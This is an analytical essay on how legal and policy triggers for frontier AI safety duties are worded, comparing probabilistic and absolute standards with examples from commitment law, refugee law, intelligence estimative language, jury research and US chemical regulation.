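# Probabilistic and absolute wording in legal triggers for frontier AI duties

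## The parts of a legal trigger

Laws and company policies now place duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The company policies, known as safety frameworks, are published documents that set out which capabilities require which safeguards. Under both, the heavier duties apply only once the facts meet a stated condition, called the trigger. The trigger often concerns a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

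Developers and regulators are seldom certain whether a model has such a capability, so the wording of the trigger matters a lot. Probabilistic wording requires only a stated degree of likelihood, such as a "material risk" or a "serious possibility". Absolute wording allows no degrees of likelihood. It requires that someone establish the danger, that the harm has already occurred, or that someone show beyond doubt that the model is safe.

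### An inconclusive test

Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model and wants to know whether it could help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen. The developer gives forty volunteers without laboratory experience a harmless stand-in for the task. Twenty use the model and twenty use a search engine. The group with the model completes more steps, which suggests some uplift, meaning an improvement in a person's ability to cause harm compared with other available resources. But with groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. One outside biologist reads the transcripts and thinks the model would get a novice past the hardest step, but another disagrees. Must the developer report the result to a government, add safeguards, or stop the release?

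Nobody can answer without knowing five things about the rule:

- the fact at issue, which may be a capability of the model, a risk that the model creates, or an incident that has already happened
- the degree of likelihood written into that fact
- the standard of proof, meaning how strongly the evidence must support the fact before a decision-maker may act on it
- the burden of proof, meaning the rule on which side loses if the evidence does not establish the fact
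- who decides.

Whether the volunteers' results matter depends on the fact at issue. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's framework, under which one trigger is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons of mass destruction. The trial bears directly on that ability. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, includes a definition based on risk. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The trial is only part of the evidence for that risk, which also depends on how many people would attempt an attack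 and what else might stop them. The law's duty to report "critical safety incidents" mostly concerns harm that has already happened, to which the trial is irrelevant.

Triggers also vary in the likelihood they require. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the California law with a version of New York's RAISE bill that covered harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A risk can be foreseeable and material even if the harm is not probable.

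### Likelihood is separate from proof

"There is proof of a 5% risk" and "there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous" are different claims. In the first case, analysts might have excellent data on a model and be sure that releasing it would add five percentage points to the chance of a mass-casualty attack over the next decade. A rule about "material risk" could apply to that model even if it demanded very strong proof. In the second case, a model may or may not be able to guide a novice through the whole process of such an attack, and the evidence makes it 95% likely that it cannot. The 5% here measures the developer's remaining uncertainty. A rule that required proof of the capability would not apply, though the danger might be very great if the model did have it.

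A statute can combine a low likelihood with a high standard of proof. California's Sexually Violent Predators Act allows the state to commit a convicted offender to a mental hospital after the prison term ends, if the offender is "likely" to commit sexually violent crimes on release. The jury must find this beyond a reasonable doubt. In *People v. Roberge* (2003), the California Supreme Court read "likely" as "a serious and well-founded risk", which can fall below 50%, and rejected the defendant's argument that it meant more likely than not. A prosecution psychologist had used a scoring tool that put the chance of another violent sexual offence at 32.7% within five years and 48.6% within ten. On figures like those, a jury could find beyond a reasonable doubt that the risk was serious and well-founded, even though the chance of another offence was below 50%.

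A strict standard of proof protects hardly anyone if the definition of danger is low enough. Vars (2012), in *Delineating Sexual Dangerousness*, asks whether a 1% chance of reoffending could count as clear and convincing evidence that someone is dangerous. Vars argues that courts have to read the standard and the definition together, and uses decision theory to weigh the harms of each kind of error and calculate the minimum likelihood of reoffending that would justify detention.

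English child-protection law distinguishes likelihood from proof more sharply. A court may take a child into care only if the child is suffering, or is "likely" to suffer, significant harm. In the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013), Lady Hale said that "likely" means a real possibility, one that "cannot sensibly be ignored" given the gravity of the harm. But the judge must find each present or past fact behind that forecast more likely than not to be true. Lord Hoffmann said in *In re B (Children)*, an earlier House of Lords case, that when a court has to decide whether something happened, "there is no room for a finding that it might have happened". In *J*, the local authority relied solely on an earlier finding that a woman was one of two people who might have injured a baby in a previous household. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal both held that this could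 not support a forecast about the children in her new household.

Applying the English approach to AI raises a difficulty that few drafters have addressed. Suppose the evidence gives a 30% chance that a model can guide a novice, and a 10% chance that somebody would use it to cause a catastrophe if it can. The combined risk is 3%, which a regulator might well call material. But a capability is arguably a present fact about the model, and a court that treated it as one would find it unproved at 30% and would then have no basis for the forecast. The regulator would do better to rely on facts it can prove, such as the number of steps the volunteers completed, and argue from them that there is a real possibility of harm. Lady Hale noted that local authorities usually have many provable facts of this kind, but there may be only a handful for a new model.

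### The usual standards of proof

The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) and the US Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case on commitment to mental hospitals, between them cover the standards that American courts use most. From weakest to strongest they are:

| Standard | What it takes | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts, and rational inferences from them, that justify a minor intrusion | Stopping a car; patting someone down for weapons |
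| Probable cause | A "fair probability" or "substantial chance" of criminal activity | Arrests; search warrants |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The fact is more likely than not | Most civil disputes; aggravating factors at sentencing |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The fact is highly probable | Civil fraud; deportation; commitment to a mental hospital |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The fact-finder is firmly convinced | Every element of a crime |

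A hunch falls below the lowest standard in the table and does not justify even a brief police stop. Preponderance is the only standard with a generally accepted number, which is anything above 50%. The judges surveyed in *Legal Standards by the Numbers* differed widely on what probability reasonable suspicion and probable cause require.

In *Addington* the US Supreme Court said that these standards "allocate the risk of error" between the two sides. The parties share that risk about equally in an ordinary dispute over money, while the state carries nearly all of it in a criminal trial. The justices chose a middle standard for commitment to hospital, partly because they doubted that anyone could prove future dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt. They reasoned that the criminal standard works in criminal trials because the question there concerns "specific, knowable facts", whereas a psychiatrist's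 forecast rests on interpretation. The volunteers' trial has the same weakness, because the developer can say precisely what the forty people did but must rely on expert judgement about what a determined attacker would do with the model next year, and in this case the experts disagree.

### Who must prove it, and to whom

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the standard is preponderance and the evidence on whether the model can guide a novice is exactly even. The duty does not apply if a regulator has to show that the capability is present, but it does apply if the developer has to show that it is absent, because whoever bears the burden fails to meet it.

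Drafters can shift the burden of proof without meaning to. In *In the matter of J*, Lady Hale repeated the reasoning from earlier cases for refusing to act on an unresolved suspicion. If judges could find a real possibility of past abuse whenever they could not rule it out, the parent "would have to prove that it did not" happen. An AI rule that applies whenever a dangerous capability "cannot be ruled out" shifts the burden in the same way, even if it doesn't mention the burden.

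Courts have also had to rule on who decides whether a trigger is met. In *People v. Superior Court (Ghilotti)* (2002), state-designated psychologists concluded that an offender no longer met the test for commitment, but the head of the mental health department read their reports and disagreed. The California Supreme Court held that the director could not simply overrule them, but that a judge could send back a report that misapplied the law, for instance by requiring a risk above 50%. The word "likely" has the same meaning throughout that statute, but the evaluators apply it first, then a judge who looks only for probable cause, and finally a jury that must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt.

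SB 53 also divides the decision among several parties. A large developer defines its own thresholds and assesses its own models against them. An employee responsible for safety has whistleblower protection if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The state Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025) and would presumably have to prove a breach to the ordinary civil standard. For most models, then, the developer initially decides what its test results mean. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts, who generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. The experts also worried that companies might underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

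### Two directions of absolute wording

A duty that applies only if harm has occurred will rarely apply. While SB 53 was before the legislature, its drafters narrowed several categories of critical safety incident to events that actually result in harm. Under such wording, the developer in the example owes nothing because nobody has been hurt. A duty that applies only if danger is certain will apply almost as rarely, because one sceptical biologist may raise enough doubt to defeat it. The typical error under both wordings is a miss, in which the duty does not apply although the danger is present.

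By contrast, a duty that applies unless danger is excluded covers nearly every frontier model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of a mechanism for pausing AI development, points out that tests for dangerous capabilities do not address unknown failure modes. So even if the volunteers with the model had done no better than the others, the developer could not have excluded danger, and the duty would still apply. The typical error under such a rule is a false alarm, where the duty applies although the danger is absent. The rule also treats models with good results the same as those with bad ones.

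Criminal law, with the most demanding standard in general use, stops short of the absolute. A jury does not need "mathematical" certainty to convict.

### What the duty costs

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the developer then has to do. The main duties, from cheapest to most expensive, are:

- reporting, as when SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to notify the state of a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
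- testing, which takes staff, computing time and perhaps outside evaluators
- safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or tighter security around the model, which also inconvenience legitimate users
- delay, when the developer holds back a release or pauses training and loses revenue while competitors continue
- shutdown, when the developer withdraws a model that customers already depend on.

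According to the Congressional Research Service, criminal procedure generally requires less proof for lighter intrusions, so an officer may pat somebody down on reasonable suspicion but needs probable cause for an arrest. An AI law could likewise require less proof for less burdensome duties. It could then require the developer to report and run a larger study after the inconclusive trial, without requiring it to cancel the release. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues broadly favoured separate thresholds for further scrutiny, extra safeguards, pausing and deployment. Beyond disclosure, though, they did not agree on what a company should do after crossing one.

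### Avoiding the question with compute

Many laws initially avoid questions of likelihood and proof by using the amount of computation that went into training the model as the trigger. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), distinguish this compute threshold from two others. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, like the US aviation rule that failures which prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They consider risk thresholds the best in principle, but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to depend on heavily. They therefore recommend capability as the main trigger for safeguards, with compute as an initial filter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body,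 reports in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds are the most common kind in company frameworks. It concedes that how to determine when a model has crossed one is still an open question.

Legislators favor compute as a trigger because developers know how much they use, often before training begins, and the figure is not ambiguous in the way that the result of a forty-person trial can be. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25 and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes, the Act presumes that a model above it has "high impact capabilities". This presumption allocates the burden of proof, so the capability counts as present unless someone shows otherwise.

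The drawback of thresholds is inaccuracy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53, calls them "imperfect proxies" that centre on what people can measure. Better algorithms can put a dangerous capability into a smaller model that falls below the threshold, while large but harmless models land above it. Developers also report the figures themselves, and no regulator has an independent technical way to check them.

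Opinions differ on how much a trigger should rely on compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would make compute the trigger even for a pause, because capability tests miss dangers nobody has thought to test for. Koessler and colleagues would not use it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, and most of the surveyed experts agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. The second view seems better for the expensive duties, because training compute doesn't measure what the volunteers managed to do or what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model performs when people use it, although the way people use a model can bring out new capabilities.

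## How people read "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint forecast on whether the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe would invade Yugoslavia that year. The agencies could not tell what Moscow would decide, but the military preparations worried them, and they concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which was responsible for such forecasts, and his *Words of Estimative Probability* describes the confusion that followed.

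A few days after the estimate came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board, all of whom had agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

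A follow-up estimate reported that Yugoslavia's neighbours had become more able to attack with little warning but repeated the phrase "serious possibility", so readers could not tell whether the authors now thought the odds were higher. Yugoslavia was not invaded in 1951, but that doesn't show whose reading was right, because an event with a 65% chance fails to happen about one time in three.

The same spread of readings would make a legal trigger hard to apply consistently. Suppose a developer must notify a regulator if there is a "serious possibility" that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and its staff put the chance at 40%. A compliance officer who reads the phrase as the board member with the lowest estimate did would notify the regulator, while one who reads it as Kent did would not, and could honestly claim to have followed the law.

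### From words to a scale

Kent thought the problem was the adjective "serious", because "possible" covers everything between the impossible and the certain. Even a three-legged horse can possibly win a race. He wanted analysts to use "possible" only for important events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to modify it. For everything else, he and his colleague Max Foster, a lawyer, drew up a scale. Their first version attached odds to eleven phrases, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, so they replaced it with a version that had five bands.

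Many colleagues resisted the scale, and Kent gave up on getting the agencies to adopt it. US analysts now use a similar one, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015). Analysts who express a likelihood in words must choose from seven terms, each with one listed synonym.

| Current term | Range | Kent's nearest term | Range |
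|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | none | |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | none | |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

"Serious possibility" is not among the directive's permitted terms. The directive also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a level of confidence, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence. Confidence concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, so separating it from likelihood is much like separating how well someone has proved a danger from how likely that danger is.

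People may not use a scale just because it is official. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief calls the directive's scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and thinks analysts are "quite unlikely" to consult it, meaning less than 30% of the time, a figure that matches none of the directive's bands. The Defense Intelligence Agency went further in 1976 when, according to a CIA history, it experimented with printing percentages in two of its major product lines.

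Kent also noticed that analysts using the scale must write "improbable" when they think there is a 30% chance of something important, and readers will probably take that as reassurance. This matters for rare but severe dangers, because a developer who follows the scale and reports that a dangerous capability is "unlikely" could mislead a regulator in the same way.

Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed how people in intelligence work understood expressions of probability and found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other terms. This agreement among analysts does not make "likely" a safe choice for drafters, because the courts in *Roberge* and *In the matter of J* both read the word as covering chances below 50%.

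### Two tests in US refugee law

Refugee law also requires officials to predict what another government would do to someone who is sent back. US law offers two kinds of protection with different wording. Under withholding of deportation, the government may not deport people to a country where their life or freedom "would be threatened" for reasons such as their political opinions. It may grant asylum to people with a "well-founded fear" of persecution.

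The US Supreme Court considered the first wording in *INS v. Stevic* (1984). Stevic, a Yugoslav, had joined an anti-Communist organisation in the United States and feared prison if he returned. The justices acknowledged that the statute did not specify how likely persecution had to be. But they noted that Congress had written "would" rather than "might" or "could", and held that persecution must be more likely than not.

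Three years later, the US Supreme Court decided *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987). A Nicaraguan woman testified that the Sandinista government had tortured and imprisoned her brother for his politics, and that it would interrogate her about him if she went back. She applied for both kinds of protection on largely the same evidence. The immigration judge required a "clear probability" of persecution for each and refused both. The justices held that this was the wrong test for asylum, because a person can have a well-founded fear of something that has less than a 50% chance of happening. They cited a legal scholar's example of a country where the authorities kill every tenth man or send him to a remote labour camp. Anyone who escaped would have good reason to fear going back. The justices added that a 10% chance of being shot or tortured does not rule out a well-founded fear, but they did not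 set a minimum.

The government argued that asylum should not have the easier test because it is the more valuable protection. Withholding only prevents deportation to the country where the person is in danger, whereas asylum can lead to permanent residence. The US Supreme Court replied that a person who passes the asylum test is only eligible for asylum, which the Attorney General can still refuse. A person who passes the stricter test has a right to withholding. An AI law could similarly allow a regulator to order more tests when there is a one-in-ten chance of a dangerous capability, and require it to order safeguards after a finding that the capability is more likely than not.

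### Two tests in Canadian refugee law

Canada's Federal Court of Appeal interpreted "serious possibility" in *Adjei v. Canada (Minister of Employment and Immigration)* (1989), a case about a Ghanaian man's refugee claim. The immigration board had looked for a "reasonable chance" of persecution or "substantial grounds for thinking" it might happen, and concluded that there was no "serious possibility" of it. The judges held that the chance must be more than minimal but need not exceed 50%. They accepted "reasonable chance" and "serious possibility" as descriptions of that test. They rejected "substantial grounds for thinking" because it seemed to them to suggest a probability, and they suspected it had led the board to require too high a chance of persecution. Lord Diplock had earlier considered the same three phrases in a British extradition case and seen "no significant difference" between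 them.

A second kind of protection in Canada covers people who face torture, whatever the reason for it. The statute requires "a danger, believed on substantial grounds to exist". In *Li v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2005), a Chinese man argued that a reasonable chance of torture should be enough, but the Federal Court of Appeal required torture to be more likely than not. It relied on an earlier decision about the United Nations Convention against Torture, in which the court had rejected both "mere possibility" and "highly probable" and chosen the balance of probabilities, a test between the two.

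That reasoning is weak at one point. The Federal Court of Appeal accepted that there could be four tests: mere possibility, reasonable chance, more likely than not, and highly probable. Ruling out the first and last leaves two, so doing so does not by itself explain why the judges chose the stricter one. Their better argument came from the statute's history. Members of Parliament knew of the earlier decision when they adopted nearly the same words as the Convention, and they could have written a lower test but did not.

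The word "serious" has two meanings in Canadian law. After *Adjei*, a "serious possibility" of persecution can be well below 50%. But the earlier torture decision, which the judges quoted with approval in *Li*, equated a "serious" risk of torture with the balance of probabilities. A drafter who copied the word into an AI law could cite Canadian authority for either reading.

### One set of facts, two results

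Suppose a Canadian board believes all of an applicant's testimony about her political work and her colleagues' arrests. On those facts, it estimates a 30% chance that the police would arrest and torture her. She passes the refugee test, because 30% is well above a minimal possibility, but fails the torture test, because 30% is below half. In both tests she has proved the same past facts to the ordinary civil standard, and the tests differ only in how likely the future harm must be.

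For her the failure may not matter much, since refugee status is enough. It matters to someone who fears torture for a reason the refugee definition doesn't cover, such as an official's private grudge. That person has only the stricter test and would lose at a 30% chance of torture. Li called it irrational to require a higher chance of torture than of persecution when both tests lead to the same protection. The judges took the argument seriously but answered that the refugee test also requires a listed reason for the persecution and a genuine fear of it.

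The same thing could happen to a developer with one model and one set of test results. If experts agree there is a 30% chance that the model can guide a novice, a law that refers to a "serious possibility" in the Canadian sense would cover the model, but a law that refers to a capability the model "would" provide probably wouldn't.

### Surveys of judges and mock jurors

Researchers have measured how people understand legal standards, mostly by asking for a percentage. *Burdens of Proof* (McCauliff, 1982) reports a survey of federal judges. Their answers averaged about 90% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, about 75% for clear and convincing evidence and about 45% for probable cause, but varied widely between judges. McCauliff also warned that inventing new standards confuses the people who have to apply them. That warning seems relevant to AI laws, whose drafters have already introduced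 "foreseeable and material risk" and "specific and substantial danger".

Such surveys have influenced at least one verdict. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* describes a case in which the District of Columbia Court of Appeals voted two to one to reverse a finding of guilt. Eyewitness testimony was the only evidence, and the majority thought a certainty of "seven or eight" was too low. They relied partly on a 1971 study in which judges had put the reasonable doubt standard above 70 to 80%.

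Lay people vary even more. Dhami et al. report that some judges and mock jurors place proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 90% or higher, while others place it much lower. Participants in Berg's *Quantification of standards of proof thresholds in criminal and civil litigation* read short case descriptions and chose thresholds of 92 to 94% for criminal cases, which is close to what lawyers would expect. For civil cases they chose 80%, although the law requires only that a claim be more likely than not. If officials also required 80% for a "more likely than not" trigger, the duty would not apply to a model with a 70% chance of having a dangerous capability.

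In 1985 Kagehiro and Stanton tested whether expressing standards of proof as percentages helps jurors apply them. Mock jurors decided a civil case under one of three standards. Some received the standard in the usual legal language and others as a percentage: 51% for preponderance, 71% for clear and convincing evidence and 91% for beyond a reasonable doubt. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a later review of this research, reports that verdicts for the plaintiff fell as the percentage rose, as they should under a stricter standard. Legal language alone did not have this effect, but combining it with percentages did.

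Better wording can also help. Horowitz and Kirkpatrick (1996), in *Concept in Search of a Definition*, gave each of 80 six-person juries one of five explanations of reasonable doubt in a trial where the evidence was either strong or weak. Jurors told they must be "firmly convinced" set the highest standard.

The largest body of evidence on probability words outside the courtroom comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines its terms numerically. In its 2007 reports, for example, "very likely" meant a chance above 90%. Budescu and colleagues showed volunteers sentences from those reports and asked what probabilities the words were meant to convey. The answers varied widely and tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended, even among volunteers who could consult the panel's table of definitions. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought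 the answers closer to the intended meaning. In 2014 the researchers reported the same pattern in a larger study covering 24 countries and 17 languages.

That finding matters for legislative drafting because statutes usually define their terms in a separate section, much like the panel's table. If readers of laws behave like the volunteers, writing "a serious possibility (at least a 10% chance)" in the duty itself will convey the meaning better than defining "serious possibility" at the front of the act. The gain may be smaller for lawyers, who are more used to looking up definitions than members of the public are.

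People do not always follow a legal standard, even when it is stated as a number. McKinlay (2017), in *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, gave 67 law students a mock civil trial in which statistical evidence put the probability of liability at 70%, 51% or 50.01%. Adding "51%" to the usual instruction did not solve the problem of wrong verdicts. Lariviere (2015), in *Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability*, similarly found that participants disregarded the civil standard even though both it and the evidence were precise. People may hesitate to blame someone on statistics alone, whatever the threshold.

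### What numbers in a statute would fix

A numerical trigger would make the threshold clear. Under a 10% trigger, the two compliance officers who disagreed about "serious possibility" would both send the notice at an estimated probability of 40%. A court reviewing a developer's decision could also see whether staff had applied the wrong threshold, which is hard to show when the threshold is stated only in words.

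Experts could still disagree about the probability under a numerical trigger such as 10%. One might put the chance that a model can guide a novice at 5% and another at 40%. But it would be clear that they disagree about the model and not about the law.

Drafters would also have to specify what the percentage refers to. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year comes to nearly 10% over a decade, so whether it exceeds a 5% limit depends on the time period. It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each fact separately or to all of them together. Suppose a regulator must show that a model can guide a novice and that users can get around its safeguards. If the two facts are independent and each has a 70% probability, each is more likely than not, but the chance that both are true is 49%.

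Legal scholars call this the conjunction paradox. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (2013) proposes resolving it by treating preponderance as a comparison between competing explanations instead of a fixed 50% threshold. On the figures above, the regulator's account has a probability of 49%. The developer could answer that the model is capable but its safeguards hold (21%), that the safeguards fail but the model is not capable (21%), or that neither fact is true (9%). The regulator's account is more probable than any of these. A statute that required "more than 50%" for the combined facts would rule out this solution, unless its drafters had anticipated the problem.

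### Objections to numbers

The best-known case against numbers comes from a dispute about criminal trials. *Decision Theory and Standards of Proof* (1981) recounts how the law professor John Kaplan proposed a mathematical model for working out how probable guilt must be before a jury convicts, and Laurence Tribe opposed it. In his 1971 article, *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe argued that numbers crowd out evidence that is hard to quantify, such as whether a witness seems honest. He also thought that a legal system should not announce how many innocent people it is prepared to convict. A jury told to convict at 95% would know that it was accepting a one-in-twenty chance that the defendant was innocent.

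The usual reply to the second objection is that courts convict some innocent people anyway, and leaving the rate unstated does not lower it. The objection is also much weaker for AI duties, because an order to run another test on a model does not condemn a person the way a conviction does. Regulators in other fields, such as aviation, already publish tolerable failure rates.

Tribe's worry about crowding out is harder to dismiss for AI. Benchmarks and volunteer trials produce figures, but how a determined attacker would adapt is hard to quantify, so an estimate based on those figures may leave that out. A developer that makes its own estimate also has a reason to arrive at 9% if the trigger is 10%. But vague wording also lets a developer shade its judgment to avoid the trigger, and it gives an outside reviewer less to check. Legislators could limit both problems by using broad probability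 bands, as Kent did, and by requiring developers to publish their reasoning along with the range.

Numbers seem better suited to the likelihood of harm than to the standard of proof. Some legal systems describe proof as a state of mind. French judges, for example, must reach an *intime conviction*, a deep personal certainty, which scholars nevertheless treat as equivalent to proof beyond a reasonable doubt (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2020). A legislature could define the danger as "at least a 10% chance" of a given harm within a given period and leave courts to apply the usual civil standard to the facts behind that estimate.

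It would still need a rule for models whose odds nobody can responsibly estimate. For such cases in intelligence reports, Kent proposed calling the event "possible", with no adjective, as a signal to start contingency planning. The equivalent in an AI law would be a modest duty, such as further testing, that applies when an important danger is possible and the developer cannot give a defensible range for its probability.

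## Toxic chemicals: three wordings in the courts

Chemical regulators have faced the choice between possibility, likelihood and proof for decades. Typically, a substance has caused cancer in rats at enormous doses, or in workers who breathed a lot of it years ago, and regulators must decide what that means for people exposed to small amounts every day. Congress gave US regulators different wording for different substances, and lawsuits by companies and campaigners show how each version worked.

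### The Delaney Clause: no exception for trivial risks

In the 1950s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed foods to contain small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, said this had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked". The Delaney clause, which became law in 1958, provides that no food additive may be "deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals. Congress put nearly the same words into the law on colour additives in 1960.

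The word "found" lets scientists decide only whether a test was appropriate and whether it showed cancer. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary then responsible for the FDA, told Congress that scientists' judgement had to stop there because nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen.

The Delaney Clause required someone to establish a danger, yet it produced more false alarms than misses because the required fact was easy to establish. The test was whether a substance could cause cancer in an animal, often at a very high dose, regardless of how likely the substance was to harm a consumer.

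In 1986, the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, despite the clause and its own finding that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA called such risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and claimed an inherent power to disregard any lifetime risk below one in a million.

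The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and the case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the judges accepted the risk figures and agreed that the risks were trivial. By the cosmetics industry's reckoning, someone who eats one peanut every 250 days runs a one-in-a-million lifetime risk from a mould toxin, and the riskier dye was nine times safer than that. Courts also generally presume that an agency may exempt trifles. Yet the judges ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", for three reasons:

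- For every other hazard of a colour additive, the statute told the FDA to weigh factors such as probable exposure. For cancer, it simply attached a ban to a finding.
- In 1960 some scientists had asked a House committee for almost exactly the exception that the FDA now wanted, and the committee had refused because it would weaken the clause.
- The committee had foreseen that science might one day identify safe doses, and it expected the agency to come back to Congress if that happened.

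The judges could also see why Congress might have wanted a rigid rule. Cancer frightened people, and legislators thought a mistaken ban would do little harm. One congresswoman said women liked bright lipsticks but would do without shades that manufacturers could not make safely. Nobody seems to have pointed out to Congress that a ban can increase risk. The D.C. Circuit gave the example of a manufacturer who is barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk and switches to one that is toxic in some other way, with a risk of one in 10 million. The second dye could be lawful because the clause covered only cancer.

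After Public Citizen sued, the FDA also tried to put the exception into the trigger. It argued that "induce cancer" was a term of art, so a dye that plainly gave animals cancer might still not "induce" it in the legal sense. The judges rejected this too. The attempt shows that rigid rules, as a side effect, give officials a reason to avoid making a finding whose consequence they cannot soften.

A pesticide residue allowed on a raw crop counted as a food additive in processed food, and so fell under the Delaney Clause, only if processing concentrated it above the limit for the raw crop. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed four pesticides that became concentrated in this way as carcinogens, but continued to allow them in foods such as raisins and peppermint oil because it considered the risk negligible. The EPA cited a National Academy of Sciences study suggesting that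 the clause could bar one pesticide while a more dangerous one stayed legal because it did not concentrate. The Ninth Circuit set the EPA's decision aside in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), saying that only Congress could adopt a more enlightened system.

The US Supreme Court declined to intervene. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*, EPA officials said at least 32 pesticides might now be banned, and the agency's former head warned that more harmful products could replace them. The decision also affected raw food. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the EPA's own policy was to cancel the raw-crop limit for any pesticide that could not get one for processed food.

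The Food Quality Protection Act of August 1996 took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause and created a new standard for them (Cross, *The Consequences of Consensus*). The EPA may now allow a residue only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's combined exposure to it. The FDA had long read its general safety clauses as requiring "reasonable certainty of no harm", and according to *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985), in the magazine *Regulation*, nobody had ever taken that to mean zero risk. The new wording still favours safety, because a residue stays illegal if the evidence is too weak to support the required certainty. But the standard is not absolute, so the EPA can approve a residue with a tiny risk.

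The original clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

### "Will endanger": lead in gasoline

The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the EPA to regulate a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon.

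Cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air, and everyone agreed that enough lead in the body is poisonous. But people also took in lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint, so nobody could isolate the harm done by exhaust. The EPA relied on studies that linked lead in the air to lead in the blood. In one, women who lived 3.7 metres from a busy highway had about a third more lead in their blood than women living farther away. In another, volunteer prisoners breathed air with about twice as much lead as the air in the most polluted cities, and the lead in their blood nearly doubled in 18 weeks. The EPA conceded that the evidence did not show harm from car emissions alone.

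In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), manufacturers of lead additives argued before the D.C. Circuit that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. They lost by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a statute about danger must allow action before harm occurs.

Wright found support in section 108 of the same Act, which covered pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health. He read this as requiring actual harm. He thought the stricter test made sense there because listing a pollutant was more disruptive than restricting a fuel additive. Listing started a nationwide programme in which states had to meet health-based limits on a fixed timetable, with cost a secondary consideration.

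The Ethyl Corporation's fallback argument was that harm must at least be "probable". Wright admitted that the dictionary definition supported this reading but refused to fix a probability. He wrote that danger combines likelihood and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can qualify as well as a greater risk of a lesser one. A 1% chance of poisoning 10,000 people and a 50% chance of poisoning 200 both come to 100 expected cases. The majority did not adopt such a formula, but its reasoning implies that the required likelihood falls as the possible harm grows.

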